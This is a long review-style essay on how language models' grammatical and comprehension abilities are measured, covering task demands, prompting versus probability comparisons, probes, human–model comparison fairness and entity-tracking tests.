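Developmental psychologists use the term *task demands* for what a test requires beyond the ability it is meant to measure, such as understanding a confusing question. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) applied this idea to 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They stress that a test with fewer task demands isn't necessarily easier. For example, larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder but still test arithmetic, while turning the problems into stories adds a task demand.

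Two of their tasks, word prediction and grammar, compared prompts with probabilities. The other two compared having a model write an answer with having it choose from a list. One of these was continuing a pattern of digits. The other used trick problems, such as this one: a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat, so how much is the coat? (The tempting answer is $3, but the right one is $1.50.)

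The more demanding method generally gave lower scores, and the gap shrank as models got larger. This trend was statistically significant on every task except the trick problems. Hu and Frank also tested one model, OLMo 7B, on digit patterns and word prediction at ten points in its training. The less demanding method revealed the ability earlier on both tasks.

A simple calculation shows how models with the same knowledge of grammar can get very different scores. Suppose that a model prefers the grammatical sentence in 90% of pairs when we compare probabilities. When we ask it instead, it handles the question properly a share q of the time and otherwise guesses:

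accuracy = 0.9q + 0.5(1 − q)

A small model with q = 0.2 would score 58%, and a large one with q = 0.95 would score 88%. The question would lower the small model's score by 32 points and the large model's by only 2.

Some of the models Hu and Frank tested were close to the extreme case. The Pythia and OLMo models, which had up to 12 billion parameters, did little or no better than chance on the grammar prompts. The gap did not shrink with size in these two families, perhaps because none of the models was large or well trained enough to handle the prompts.

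Comparing how well models write answers with how well they choose them gives weaker evidence. A model that was only guessing would almost never write the right answer to the coat problem, but would choose it from two options half the time. This would produce a large gap between the scores without any hidden ability. Small models may have larger gaps on these tasks partly because they guess more. The grammar test doesn't have this problem, since guessing gives 50% with either method.

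In *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, He, Nie and colleagues (2024) compared three ways of testing models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, both before and after training to follow instructions. On syntax, the models averaged 56.1% when prompted, while a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read a property such as grammaticality from a model's internal activity, scored 97%. Comparing probabilities gave results in between. Instruction training raised the prompted scores on grammar but hardly changed what the probe could read. The 97% and 56.1% aren't directly comparable, because the probe learned from labelled examples and the prompted models saw none. The researchers lowered the probe's score to allow for what a probe could learn from random numbers, but this doesn't remove that difference.

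### When prompts give better results

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested 21 models on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when the researchers compared probabilities, and larger models did better with prompts.

Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, found a case where measuring probabilities seems to hide an ability. The paper tested stress, marked with capitals, boldface and similar devices. If someone asks "Who did Phil give a book to?", the answer "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" fits, but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. All 17 models, with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters, scored above chance when judged by the probabilities they gave the sentences. The small models did badly when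 prompted, but the best score by either method, 95.3%, came from prompting Google's Gemma 4 31B to say which sentence was better.

Pasternak's explanation is that models seldom write stressed words unless asked to, so both sentences are improbable and the difference between their probabilities is a weaker indication of whether the stress is in the right place. In a prompt, the stressed words are part of the input, so it doesn't matter how likely the model is to write them. To test this, Pasternak replaced the capitals and boldface with random strings of punctuation, which models are even less likely to write. Accuracy fell more for probabilities than for prompts that showed both sentences, and the number of cases in which such a prompt significantly beat probabilities rose from 5 to 12. Comparing probabilities therefore adds a demand of its own when both sentences are unlike what the model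 would write.

*Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports higher scores when models are prompted. It tests whether models draw inferences such as the one from "some" to "not all". But it scores models by how often they answer that the inference is true, so a model that tends to agree with everything would do well. This makes the result much less convincing than Pasternak's.

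On some discourse tasks, a model's word probabilities don't show how it interprets the text. If a text about John and Bill continues with "he", the model gives "he" a single probability, whichever man the word refers to. *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (2025) therefore asks the models who "he" is. The dog-and-cat test avoids the problem by repeating the noun.

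These results also raise a doubt about what the two methods have in common. Hu and Levy argue that a model that fails a prompt may have the relevant information in its probabilities but be unable to access it. Song and colleagues measured agreement between the two methods with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when the methods agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was about 0.25, even though most models were accurate with both methods. They also found no sign that a model's answers predict its own probabilities better than they predict those of a very similar model, such as one that differs only in the random numbers used at the start of training.

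A model may therefore use different knowledge to answer prompts than it uses to produce text. Pasternak compares the two to comprehension and production in people, and suggests that both are needed for a full picture of a model's competence. If that is right, a model that passes when tested by probability but fails when prompted has one of these abilities and may really lack the other.

### Three kinds of auxiliary factor

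In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf distinguish three things that can keep a model from showing an ability, one of which is a confusing question.

*Task demands* come from the test. Millière and Rathkopf's main example is the grammar prompts, which require a model to make judgments about grammar. They call this demand genuine because it lowers performance, and auxiliary because making such judgments is conceptually independent of being sensitive to grammar.

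It can be hard to decide whether a task demand is independent of the ability being tested. Taylor Webb and colleagues found in 2023 that models did at least as well as the average person on puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, found that the models did worse, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's team replied that the new puzzles required counting positions in the shuffled alphabet, which the models could not do reliably without tools. People have to keep track of positions too, but that is easy with the alphabet in front of them. Whether the models' errors count against their analogical reasoning depends on whether that ability includes finding the letter two places further on in an unfamiliar order.

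*Computational bottlenecks* limit how much processing a model can do before it answers, much as having to work in one's head limits the mathematics one can do. A standard model does a fixed amount of processing for each token, and writing out its reasoning lets it do more. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* gives an example from Huginn-0125, an experimental model that can repeat some of its internal processing as many times as the researcher chooses, without writing anything. Millière and Rathkopf gave it an item from WinoGrande, a set of common-sense problems. Someone puts glow sticks in jars to make small lamps but needs larger jars "because the ___ were too big", and the model has to fill the gap. The model preferred "jars", which is wrong, after a few repetitions, but switched to "glow sticks" after more.

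This example shows that the amount of computation can change an answer, but one item with two options is weak evidence of an ability. Any change from the wrong answer gives the right one, and the model may just have drifted towards "glow sticks". A better test would add the same sentence ending in "too small", where the answer is "jars". If the model gets both right after more steps, it is using the sentence and not just favouring one phrase. The team who built the model found stronger evidence, which is that its scores on whole benchmarks rose with more repetitions.

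*Mechanistic interference* happens when a network has a mechanism that can solve a problem but another process disrupts it. Similarly, a bilingual child may struggle on a vocabulary test when words from one language interfere with the other. Millière and Rathkopf's example is a small network trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, in which 9 + 5 is 2. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that such a network first memorizes answers and later develops a general method. The memorized answers can still interfere with new sums until further training removes them. *How Language Models Process Negation* describes what seems to be a similar case, in which late attention modules override a model's correct processing of negation.

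One could object that interference only shows the competence is fragile. Millière and Rathkopf reply that researchers can isolate the general method and show that it works, even if something else sometimes suppresses its output. This is a good reason to say that the network has the method, though it doesn't make the network any more reliable.

### The argument that models have no hidden competence

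The linguist Roni Katzir argues in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2023) that the distinction between competence and performance doesn't apply to language models. On his view, their behaviour directly reflects their competence, and "when they fail it is their competence that is ...".

The argument is about centre-embedded sentences, in which one clause sits inside another, like Chomsky's sentence about the man, the boy and the students. People can often work these out if they have more time. Katzir asked GPT-3.5 what the mouse and the cat did in "The mouse that the cat that the dog painted taught sang". The mouse sang and the cat taught it, but the model replied that the sentence was ambiguous. When Katzir told it to think a bit longer, it apologized and gave the same answer. On Katzir's view, a model that has the right analysis of such a sentence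 never fails on it because it runs out of memory.

Ziv, Lan, Katzir and colleagues (2026) develop the argument in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*. They point out that people find centre-embedded sentences harder with each added level and easier when the innermost noun is a pronoun. Limited working memory explains this better than a rule of grammar would, since a sentence that breaks a rule, such as "John ate apple the", is simply bad. They see no reason to think that more time or memory would change how current models handle centre-embedding.

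Both papers also argue that models don't separate what is likely from what is correct. People know that "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" is a mistake, though a common one. They also know that a sentence can be correct even if nobody would ever say it. A model's probabilities measure only how likely a text is. Ziv and colleagues use probabilities to compare pairs of sentences, but they don't accept that a higher probability means the model treats the sentence as correct. They also doubt that prompts reveal a notion of correctness in the model.

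Katzir's claim is partly a matter of definition. If a model's competence includes everything that affects its output, a failure always reflects its competence. By that standard, a network that has a general method for addition but gives a memorized wrong answer isn't competent at addition. But Katzir also claims that more time and resources don't help the models, and we can test that.

### Does more computation help?

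Telling GPT-3.5 to think longer was not a good test, because the model didn't work through the sentence before replying. *Reasoning models*, which developers train to write out intermediate steps before answering, allow a better test. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) reports how Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude models handled centre-embedded sentences without such steps. Their accuracy fell steadily from about 80% at the lowest level of complexity to between 24% and 52% at the sixth. From the third level on, they did better when the right answer described a plausible event. So the difficulty grows gradually in models too, as Ziv and colleagues describe in people.

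*Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) compares models with and without written reasoning. Reasoning made weak models worse, but it helped models above a certain size with double centre-embedding. Katzir's claim that more time does not help is therefore false for these models.

This doesn't settle the argument about grammar, because the model's reasoning may work differently from a person's second look at a sentence. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 typically wrote about 1,000 tokens even about simple sentences, and that it explicitly discussed their grammatical structure, which ordinary speakers don't need to do. The model could be applying rules described in its training text, as a student might work through a foreign sentence with a grammar book. The effect of reasoning also varied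 with the kind of sentence, and it often lowered accuracy on garden-path sentences, which lead the reader to a wrong first analysis, such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods".

Even so, the student with the grammar book does eventually understand the sentence. If we want to know whether a model can work out who taught the mouse, reasoning that reliably gives the right answer is evidence that it can. Katzir and Ziv and colleagues ask instead whether the models are good theories of how people know a language. For that question, it matters whether the model reaches the answer the way people do.

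More computation also doesn't affect the difference between likely and correct, which Katzir called "entirely foreign" to these models. Ziv and colleagues allowed that research on the inner workings of models might one day find a notion of correctness there. A few months later, Wang, Qiu and colleagues reported evidence of one in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026). They made damaged copies of 50,000 ordinary sentences by inserting, deleting or shuffling words, and trained a probe to tell the originals from the copies using a model's internal activity. They then tested the probe on sets of sentences that linguists had judged.

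The probe separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than the model's probabilities did, but it was worse at separating plausible from implausible ones. This suggests that it wasn't just measuring how likely a sentence was. It also worked in other languages, although Wang and colleagues had trained it only on English. In pairs of one grammatical and one ungrammatical Swedish sentence, the probe for Gemma-2-9B scored the grammatical one higher 83% of the time, while the model gave it the higher probability 66% of the time.

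This is good evidence against the "entirely foreign" claim. It shows that the models contain information about grammaticality that their probabilities don't fully reflect, but not that they use this information when they write. It also doesn't address another of Katzir's arguments, that children learn rules from far less text than models need.

### When is it legitimate to excuse a failure?

As with masked abilities, someone could use auxiliary factors to explain away every failure. They could say that a model failed a prompted test because the question was confusing, failed a probability test because the sentences were unlike anything it would write, or failed both because it needed more computation. Millière and Rathkopf count a failure against competence only under fair conditions, where no auxiliary factor interferes. Without some limit on what counts as an auxiliary factor, no failure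 could be evidence against competence.

An excuse should therefore meet three conditions:

1. There is evidence for the demand apart from the failure it is supposed to excuse.
2. Removing the demand restores success.
3. Removing the demand doesn't supply the answer.

In an *n-back* task, the participant sees a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter n places earlier. GPT-3.5 did worse as n increased, and some researchers took this as a sign of limited working memory. Hu and Lewis point out in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* that it is often unclear whether a model lacks the ability or has misunderstood the task. A researcher who suspects a misunderstanding needs evidence beyond the low scores, such as answers to a 3-back task that would be correct for a 1-back task.

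The second condition makes the explanation testable. If a model still fails when the supposed obstacle is removed, the obstacle was not the reason it failed, or not the only one.

The third is necessary because a researcher can make almost any test easy enough to pass. For example, Zhu and Frank found that GPT-3 tends to prefer the nearer noun, which might interfere with an ability to follow which animal John owns. GPT-3 was more accurate when the dog came last, as in "John doesn't own a cat but he owns a dog". But this change supplies the answer, since a model that always chose the last noun would also be right, so the higher accuracy doesn't show that GPT-3 has the ability. A better test would disable the part of the network responsible for the tendency and check whether accuracy improves in both orders.

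The excuse for poor results on grammar prompts meets all three conditions. The evidence that the question adds a demand comes from word prediction, where it lowered scores even though it asked for something the models compute anyway. Models generally do better when the researcher removes the question and compares the probabilities of the two sentences. This doesn't supply the answer, because the sentences are the same and nothing hints at which is grammatical. The excuse supports only the limited conclusion that the model is sensitive to the rule, not that it can answer questions about grammar.

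The same excuse doesn't work for another of Katzir's examples. In English, if two clauses joined by "and" describe the same person, and one has a gap where that person would be mentioned, the other needs a gap too. So it is grammatical to say that someone arrives "that Mary met yesterday and that John will talk to Ed about tomorrow". It is ungrammatical if John will instead talk to Ed "about his new idea", because "his new idea" fills the gap after "about". Katzir asked GPT-4 in 2023 which version was better, and it chose the ungrammatical one.

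This was a metalinguistic question, so the prompt might explain GPT-4's failure. That explanation is untested, because OpenAI did not give researchers access to its chat models' probabilities. Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Katzir had already tested four other models on the same rule by comparing probabilities, and all four failed. They counted a model as right if it preferred the grammatical sentence by any margin, a standard that Ziv and colleagues call "extremely lenient". Those four models failed even without the question, so the second condition isn't met for them.

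This excuse also doesn't apply to GPT-3's mistakes about the dog and the cat, because Schuster and Linzen compared probabilities instead of asking the model for a judgment.

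## Are people and models tested under equal conditions?

Tests can make irrelevant demands on people as well as on models, and a difference in those demands may explain the gap between human and model scores. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that a difference in behaviour is good evidence of a difference in capacity only after researchers have allowed for the limits on people and models.

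Psychologists already adjust their tests for infants' limitations. Infants drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but this may be because they can't control their hands well. When infants watch a puppet show instead, they stare longer at an object that floats than at one that rests on a surface, so they seem to expect things to fall.

Firestone makes three recommendations for comparing people with machines:

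- *Put human limits on the machine.* Changes too small for people to see can make an image-recognition network misclassify a picture. When researchers designed changes that had to fool networks through a simulated human retina, a cat altered to look like a dog to the networks also looked like a dog to people who saw it briefly.
- *Put the machine's limits on people.* For example, a network may have to choose from a fixed list of labels, while people can answer in their own words.
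- *Fit the task to each side.* Psychologists reward rats with water and adults with money, because money means nothing to a rat.

One of Firestone's examples concerns the fixed list of permitted answers. Some networks confidently label certain patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. A person would more likely describe one of these images as grey bars above a swirl, but the network can't give that answer. When Zhou and Firestone showed people the images with the network's label and one or more random alternatives, such as "bagel" or "school bus", people chose the network's label more often than chance would predict. This shows that the list caused part of the difference between people's and networks' answers, although beating chance is an easy test to pass and doesn't show that people and networks see the images in the same way.

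Some differences between people and models remain under fair testing. Nine image networks were at or near chance when judging whether two simple shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Firestone argues that none of his three adjustments would help. People did better, so giving the networks human limits wouldn't raise their scores. People and networks chose between the same two answers, and the task doesn't specially suit people, since ducklings and insects manage similar ones. He concludes that those networks, which date from before 2020, really lacked something.

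### Nested sentences

Researchers have also compared people and models on centre-embedded sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red". The outer verb, "are", must agree with "keys", and the inner verb, "holds", with "man". In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) tested four sizes of GPT-2 on such sentences, counting a model as right if it gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one.

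Without the words "near the cabinet", the models made almost no errors on the inner verb. With them, all four fell below chance in one condition, where the first and third nouns were plural and the second was singular. After "The keys that the man near the cabinets", they usually ranked "hold" above "holds". Random guessing would be right half the time, so something was pushing the models towards the wrong verb, probably the plural nouns on either side of "man". They stayed above chance on the outer verb, although it is further from its subject.

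The human results came from an earlier experiment with Italian speakers, reported in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020). People also made more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one, but they stayed above chance. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that transformers, the type of network behind GPT-2 and nearly all later language models, fall short in handling nested structures.

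Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the people and the models had been prepared differently. According to Millière, the people had received instructions, examples and feedback on their answers, while the models had received only the test sentences. Lampinen therefore gave two versions of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model, a few example sentences before each item. According to the summary in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, with two examples the 7-billion-parameter version did at least as well as people, and better on some of the more complex sentences. The 70-billion-parameter version did better than people on almost all the nested structures. Both versions improved significantly with eight examples.

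Lampinen also reanalysed the human data and found that people seemed to be near chance the first few times they met the difficult structures, even after training.

### Do examples teach the task?

The two example sentences more likely showed Chinchilla what kind of text to expect than taught it the rule it was supposed to know already. Two sentences are very little to learn a rule of grammar from, and they contained less information than the people had received. A language model predicts what people write, and people sometimes write things like "the man near the cabinets hold". Such a mistake is less likely to come next after two careful, correct sentences.

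The examples could still have revealed part of the answer, for instance if their inner verbs were usually singular. One way to check is to vary the examples. If correct sentences without any nesting help as much as nested ones, the model is using the examples to learn what the task is. If only nested sentences with the same pattern of singular and plural nouns help, the model may be copying the pattern.

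The models also differed. Chinchilla is larger than GPT-2, so it might have done better even without examples. Size alone probably doesn't explain its better result, because the even larger GPT-3 did not beat chance without examples in the condition where GPT-2 did worst. But Chinchilla was trained on more text than GPT-3, so comparing the same model with and without examples gives the cleanest evidence.

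If the examples did teach Chinchilla something, the longer training presumably taught people something too. In that case, people's results don't show how well they handle these sentences unprepared, and the reanalysis suggests they don't handle them very well. A fair test could prepare both people and models, or neither. Given Lampinen's results, comparing trained people with unprepared models can't show that only people have the ability.

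People and models can be equally prepared for a test and still take it under unequal conditions. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* describes an argument by Oh and Linzen that models have an advantage on such tasks because they have perfect access to the earlier words, while people have to remember them. Chinchilla might therefore have scored higher because of better memory rather than a better grasp of grammar.

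### The dispute over grammaticality judgements

In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked people and three OpenAI models the same question, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" They used 80 sentences, ten for each of eight constructions, and half of the sentences were ungrammatical. They asked each model about every sentence ten times.

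The models were right 59.0%, 55.6% and 57.0% of the time, and none was above chance on the ungrammatical sentences. They tended to say yes, and the second model, davinci-003, did so 89.1% of the time. Given its accuracy, this means it accepted about 95% of the grammatical sentences and about 84% of the ungrammatical ones. When the models were given the same sentence again, their answer differed from the previous one about a fifth of the time. The 80 human participants were much more accurate on the ungrammatical sentences and answered them more consistently.

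People and models answered the same question, but under different conditions. The models answered freely and the researchers coded their replies, while people pressed one of two keys. The researchers excluded 14 participants who failed attention checks. They ran the models at default settings, which make the wording of replies partly random and may have caused some of the instability. That randomness doesn't explain the low accuracy, which remained when the researchers counted only each model's most common answer to a sentence.

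Perhaps the most important difference, though the least obvious, is that each person judged only one construction, while the models got all eight mixed together. Each person saw five grammatical and five ungrammatical sentences ten times each, so they could learn which contrast was being tested, and their accuracy did improve during the test.

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, replied that such a metalinguistic question tests more than grammar. They paired each of the 80 sentences with one that differed only in the grammatical feature under test, then checked which sentence in each pair a model gave the higher probability. The models scored at or near ceiling on every construction except centre-embedding, on which people in the original study were right only 47.1% of the time.

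Hu and colleagues also compared the models with people sentence by sentence. *Surprisal* is the negative logarithm of a probability, so an improbable sentence has high surprisal. The higher a sentence's surprisal relative to its partner's, the fewer people accepted it, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67 for the two models they report. This is weaker evidence of human likeness than it seems, because the sentences included both grammatical and ungrammatical ones, and any two judges who mostly got them right would correlate strongly. To show a finer similarity, the models would have to match people's judgements *within* each group.

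People also disagreed with the answer key. For example, 43% accepted "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which Dentella and colleagues had classified as ungrammatical. Some participants consistently accepted "themselves" as a singular pronoun, which looks more like a difference between dialects or speakers than a lapse of attention.

Finally, Hu and colleagues gave four models the exact instructions that people saw, including the choice between two letters. The bias towards yes disappeared in all but one model. The two older models were still near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than people. This result doesn't depend on comparing probabilities, so it is the hardest for critics to dismiss.

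### Three warnings

The original team, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), answered in *Reply to Hu et al* that Hu and colleagues had overestimated the models by holding them and people to different standards. They give three warnings in a longer paper.

*Unlicensed generalization* means drawing a conclusion about general ability from one task. A model that matches people on one test may not match them on others, just as a clock that shows the right time when we look at it may have stopped. The researchers who give this warning add that one failure doesn't predict failure everywhere, and that their own claim had been only about judging grammaticality. The warning is right, but they didn't always follow it in their 2023 paper. They suggested there that the simplest explanation of the models' answers was that the models had learned "neither the relevant rules of grammar" nor the meanings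 of words. Low scores on 80 judgement questions don't support such a broad claim.

They also warn against claiming human likeness without human data for the same measure. Hu and colleagues used human data of a different kind. They compared models' probabilities with people's judgements, because nobody can directly measure the probability a person gives a sentence. The warning also applies to models that do better than people. Such a model may well have the competence, but its higher score is still a difference from people.

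The third warning is about *double standards*. People judged one sentence at a time, while the probability test gave the models credit for ranking two sentences correctly. Leivada and colleagues argue that if probability reflected grammaticality, some threshold should separate the grammatical sentences above it from the ungrammatical ones below. In the data that Hu and colleagues had published, the best threshold classified only 60% of the sentences correctly for one model and 58% for the other, about the same as the models' original answers. For 13 other models, the best thresholds classified between 55% and 61% correctly.

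The critics also checked the replies to the two-letter prompt. Hu and colleagues had counted as right at least one reply that gave a new sentence followed by the letter for "correct". After stricter coding, people did better than the two older models. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 still did well, and the critics suggested that their training data might have included the test sentences from the internet. That is possible, but they gave no direct evidence.

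### Why there is no threshold

The threshold argument sounds reasonable, but it fails because a sentence can be improbable for reasons unrelated to grammar. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, treat a sentence's probability as depending on its message m and on whether the writer expresses that message grammatically (g = 1) or with an error (g = 0):

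P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

The sum includes every message the sentence could express, with or without errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that any particular error makes a sentence a thousand times less probable, and that one message is ten thousand times more common than another.

| | Grammatical sentence | Sentence with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Common message | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
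| Rare message | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 trillion |

Each grammatical sentence is far more probable than its ungrammatical partner. But the ungrammatical sentence about the common message is ten times more probable than the grammatical sentence about the rare one, so no probability threshold can separate the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones. In a real case, GPT-2 gave "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", because people seldom write about more than one moon. Comparing sentences with the same message removes the influence of how common the message is.

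The researchers tested the theory on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. As the theory predicts, grammatical and ungrammatical sentences overlapped heavily in probability when they weren't paired. The overlap therefore isn't evidence about whether a model has the grammar, and that evidence has to come from comparing the sentences within each pair.

Researchers need pairs to separate grammar from everything else that affects probability. Leivada and colleagues could still object that people don't need pairs, but that doesn't show that models do. A researcher with access to a model's internal activity can do without pairs. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, took the average internal activity for grammatical sentences and subtracted the average for ungrammatical ones. They then classified new sentences, one at a time,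 by which side of the dividing line between these averages they fell on. This method separated the two kinds in 25 models, and differences in probability or plausibility did not fully explain the result. But it needed labelled sentences to find the dividing line, and it doesn't show that a model could report the difference if asked.

### Later rounds

By 2025 the critics' own tests showed an improvement. *Language in vivo vs. in silico* reports that ChatGPT-4 was significantly better at judging grammaticality than ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard.

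The dispute had also spread from grammar to comprehension. In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2024) avoided the word "grammatical" and asked about meaning instead. For example, they gave the sentence "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary" and asked whether Mary had deceived Lucy. Seven models averaged about chance, although GPT-4 got 83%. The 400 human participants scored about 90%.

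In *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements*, Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 120 people. Those who could reread the text while answering scored 85.2%, and those who saw the question only after the text disappeared scored 73.0%. Including very easy attention checks, such as whether a red door is red, had raised the original human score.

About 40% of the questions used verbs such as "kiss" and "hug", which often describe something mutual. If Mary kissed Alice, was Mary kissed? The answer key listed "no" as correct, but someone might reasonably guess that Alice kissed Mary back. People and the weakest models made more errors on these questions. When new participants checked 840 of the models' longer answers, at least four in five of them agreed that 191 answers marked wrong were right. They rejected 54 that the original researchers had marked right.

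Two reasoning models, o1-mini and GPT-5, beat people whether or not the people could reread the text. Two older models, GPT-4 and Falcon, beat only the people who couldn't reread. Rakshit and colleagues think the condition without rereading is the better comparison because it is closer to ordinary comprehension. But a model has access to the whole text while it answers, so letting people reread is the more equal condition. In that condition, people still did better than the original seven models, though only slightly better than GPT-4.

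### Same procedure or same difficulty?

Dentella's team wants people and models to be tested with the same procedure. Otherwise, they argue, defenders of the models could dismiss any test a model fails by calling it unsuitable, and the claim that models have human-like language could never be refuted. They also doubt that the models misunderstood the question about grammar, because the models gave no error messages. The second argument is weak, since a model that misunderstands a question normally just answers it wrongly.

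It is reasonable to worry that changing a test's procedure for models will excuse their failures, but using the same procedure for people and models doesn't solve the problem. Spoken English is a much harder test of language for a chimpanzee than for a child, because a chimpanzee's vocal tract may not be able to make the sounds. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim. Nim learned some words but never mastered the grammar, which shows that a claim can still be refuted after the procedure is changed to make the test fairer.

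"Same difficulty" is closer to what we want, but only the demands irrelevant to the ability being tested should be equally light for people and models. The test as a whole should be harder for a model that lacks the ability. Leivada and colleagues object that judging sentences is extremely easy for people, so it can't count as a demanding task. But a task that is easy for people may still be hard for a model, and we can check this separately. Hu and Levy did so when they found that models were worse at predicting the next word when asked for it.

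The fair standard depends on the claim. Someone who says that models judge grammar as people do has to ask both for judgements under the same conditions, and by that standard Dentella and colleagues were right about the three models they tested. But before concluding that a model lacks the rules of grammar, a researcher has to remove any obstacles that could keep it from showing that it has them. Hu and colleagues have the better case on that claim, because even the older models passed the paired test.

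The dog-and-cat test also used different procedures for people and models: people chose between two continuations, while the models had no question to answer. That probably didn't put the models at a disadvantage, but GPT-3 was given only the context before each continuation. Lampinen's results leave open the possibility that it would have scored higher with a few short, coherent texts before each item.

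## How well do people do on these tasks, and what does a human ceiling prove?

Many researchers never measure how well people do on their tests. Only about a third of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed compared models with people. Researchers can reasonably assume that people would do well on "John owns a dog but he doesn't own a cat", but that assumption is less safe for a longer text in which several things change.

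### The boxes task

In *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, Kim and Schuster (2023) tested whether models can follow such changes. The model reads a description of seven boxes and their contents, followed by up to 12 operations that put objects in, take them out or move them between boxes. Suppose Box 1 contains a book and Box 2 an apple, and the text says to move the book into Box 2. The model must then complete "Box 2 contains", and its answer is correct only if it names the apple and the book and nothing else.

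Kim and Schuster designed the task after finding a flaw in an earlier one. Belinda Li and colleagues had described seven beakers of coloured liquid and instructions to pour, mix or drain them. A probe that read a language model's internal activity gave the right state for about three quarters of the beakers. But each instruction affects at most two beakers, so 62.7% of the states were the same as at the start. In another 24.9% of cases a beaker had become empty, which can be inferred from a word like "drain". The probe was right in 3.1% of the remaining cases.

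Kim and Schuster reported their results by how many operations had affected a box, because a model can get an unchanged box right by copying its opening description. GPT-3 and Google's Flan-T5 mostly copied that description even for boxes that had changed. A version of GPT-3.5, text-davinci-003, did better than random guesses from the objects mentioned alongside the box. Its accuracy fell as operations accumulated, but after seven it still named the exact contents more than a quarter of the time. It did only slightly worse when the worked examples in the prompt used different wording from the test, so it wasn't just filling in a template.

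OpenAI had trained the GPT-3.5 models on computer code as well as text. Kim and Schuster suggested that the code helped because writing it correctly requires tracking the values of variables. To test this, Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, compared open models with versions trained further on code. The extra code clearly helped Meta's 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. It also helped a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, whose extra training included about 2 trillion tokens of code. Two other small models gained little, and extra training on mathematics had no consistent benefit. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Code Llama, was correct for 64.9% of the boxes whose contents had changed.

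Later work, such as *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), has used the task to study what happens inside models. But neither Kim and Schuster nor the 2024 follow-up tested any people, so we don't know how 64.9% compares with human performance. Kim and Schuster acknowledged that few people, if any, could keep seven boxes in memory. They thought a fair comparison would let people reread the text, because a model can look back at every word. They reported having no trouble with the task when they could reread it. As two linguists who designed the test, they aren't a typical sample, but they are probably right that most people could do it with the text in front of them. The human score might be near zero for people who hear the text once and near 100% for people who can reread it and take notes.

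### Stories about moved objects

Drożdż and Heilbron wanted a test that was closer to ordinary reading and included a human score. In their short stories, someone tidies a room. The simplest stories have one object and one place. For example, Dora puts a book into the basket, and the question is where the book is. Stories at the fourth level of complexity have three objects and three places. In one, Emma puts a photo into the basket, then finds a pen in the box and moves it to the drawer. She finds a watch in the drawer and puts it into the basket. The question can be about any of the three objects.

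The researchers recruited 48 native English speakers. Each read 36 test stories, answering an open question ("The watch is in the …") about half of them and choosing between two continuations for the other half. They had at most 40 seconds to read a story and 15 seconds to answer. The time limits were meant to keep the task close to normal comprehension and leave little chance to take notes or ask a chatbot. The researchers also tested the models in two ways, either by having them write a one-word answer or by comparing the probabilities they gave to the two continuations.

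People were far from perfect, even on the simplest stories.

| Human accuracy | One object, one place | Three objects, three places | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | 87.2% | 65.0% | 75.3% |
| Choice of two | 89.0% | 76.0% | 79.3% |

Each step up in complexity lowered the odds of a right answer by about a third. Whether the story mentioned the object early or late made no significant difference.

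Two models from 2024, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, stayed near the maximum at every level. Drożdż and Heilbron also tested Pythia, a family of base models, to find out how small a model could be and still do the task. When they compared probabilities, accuracy rose from 53.5% for the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, to 89.6% for the largest, with 12 billion. A model with 410 million parameters already matched people. Like people, small models did worse on more complex stories.

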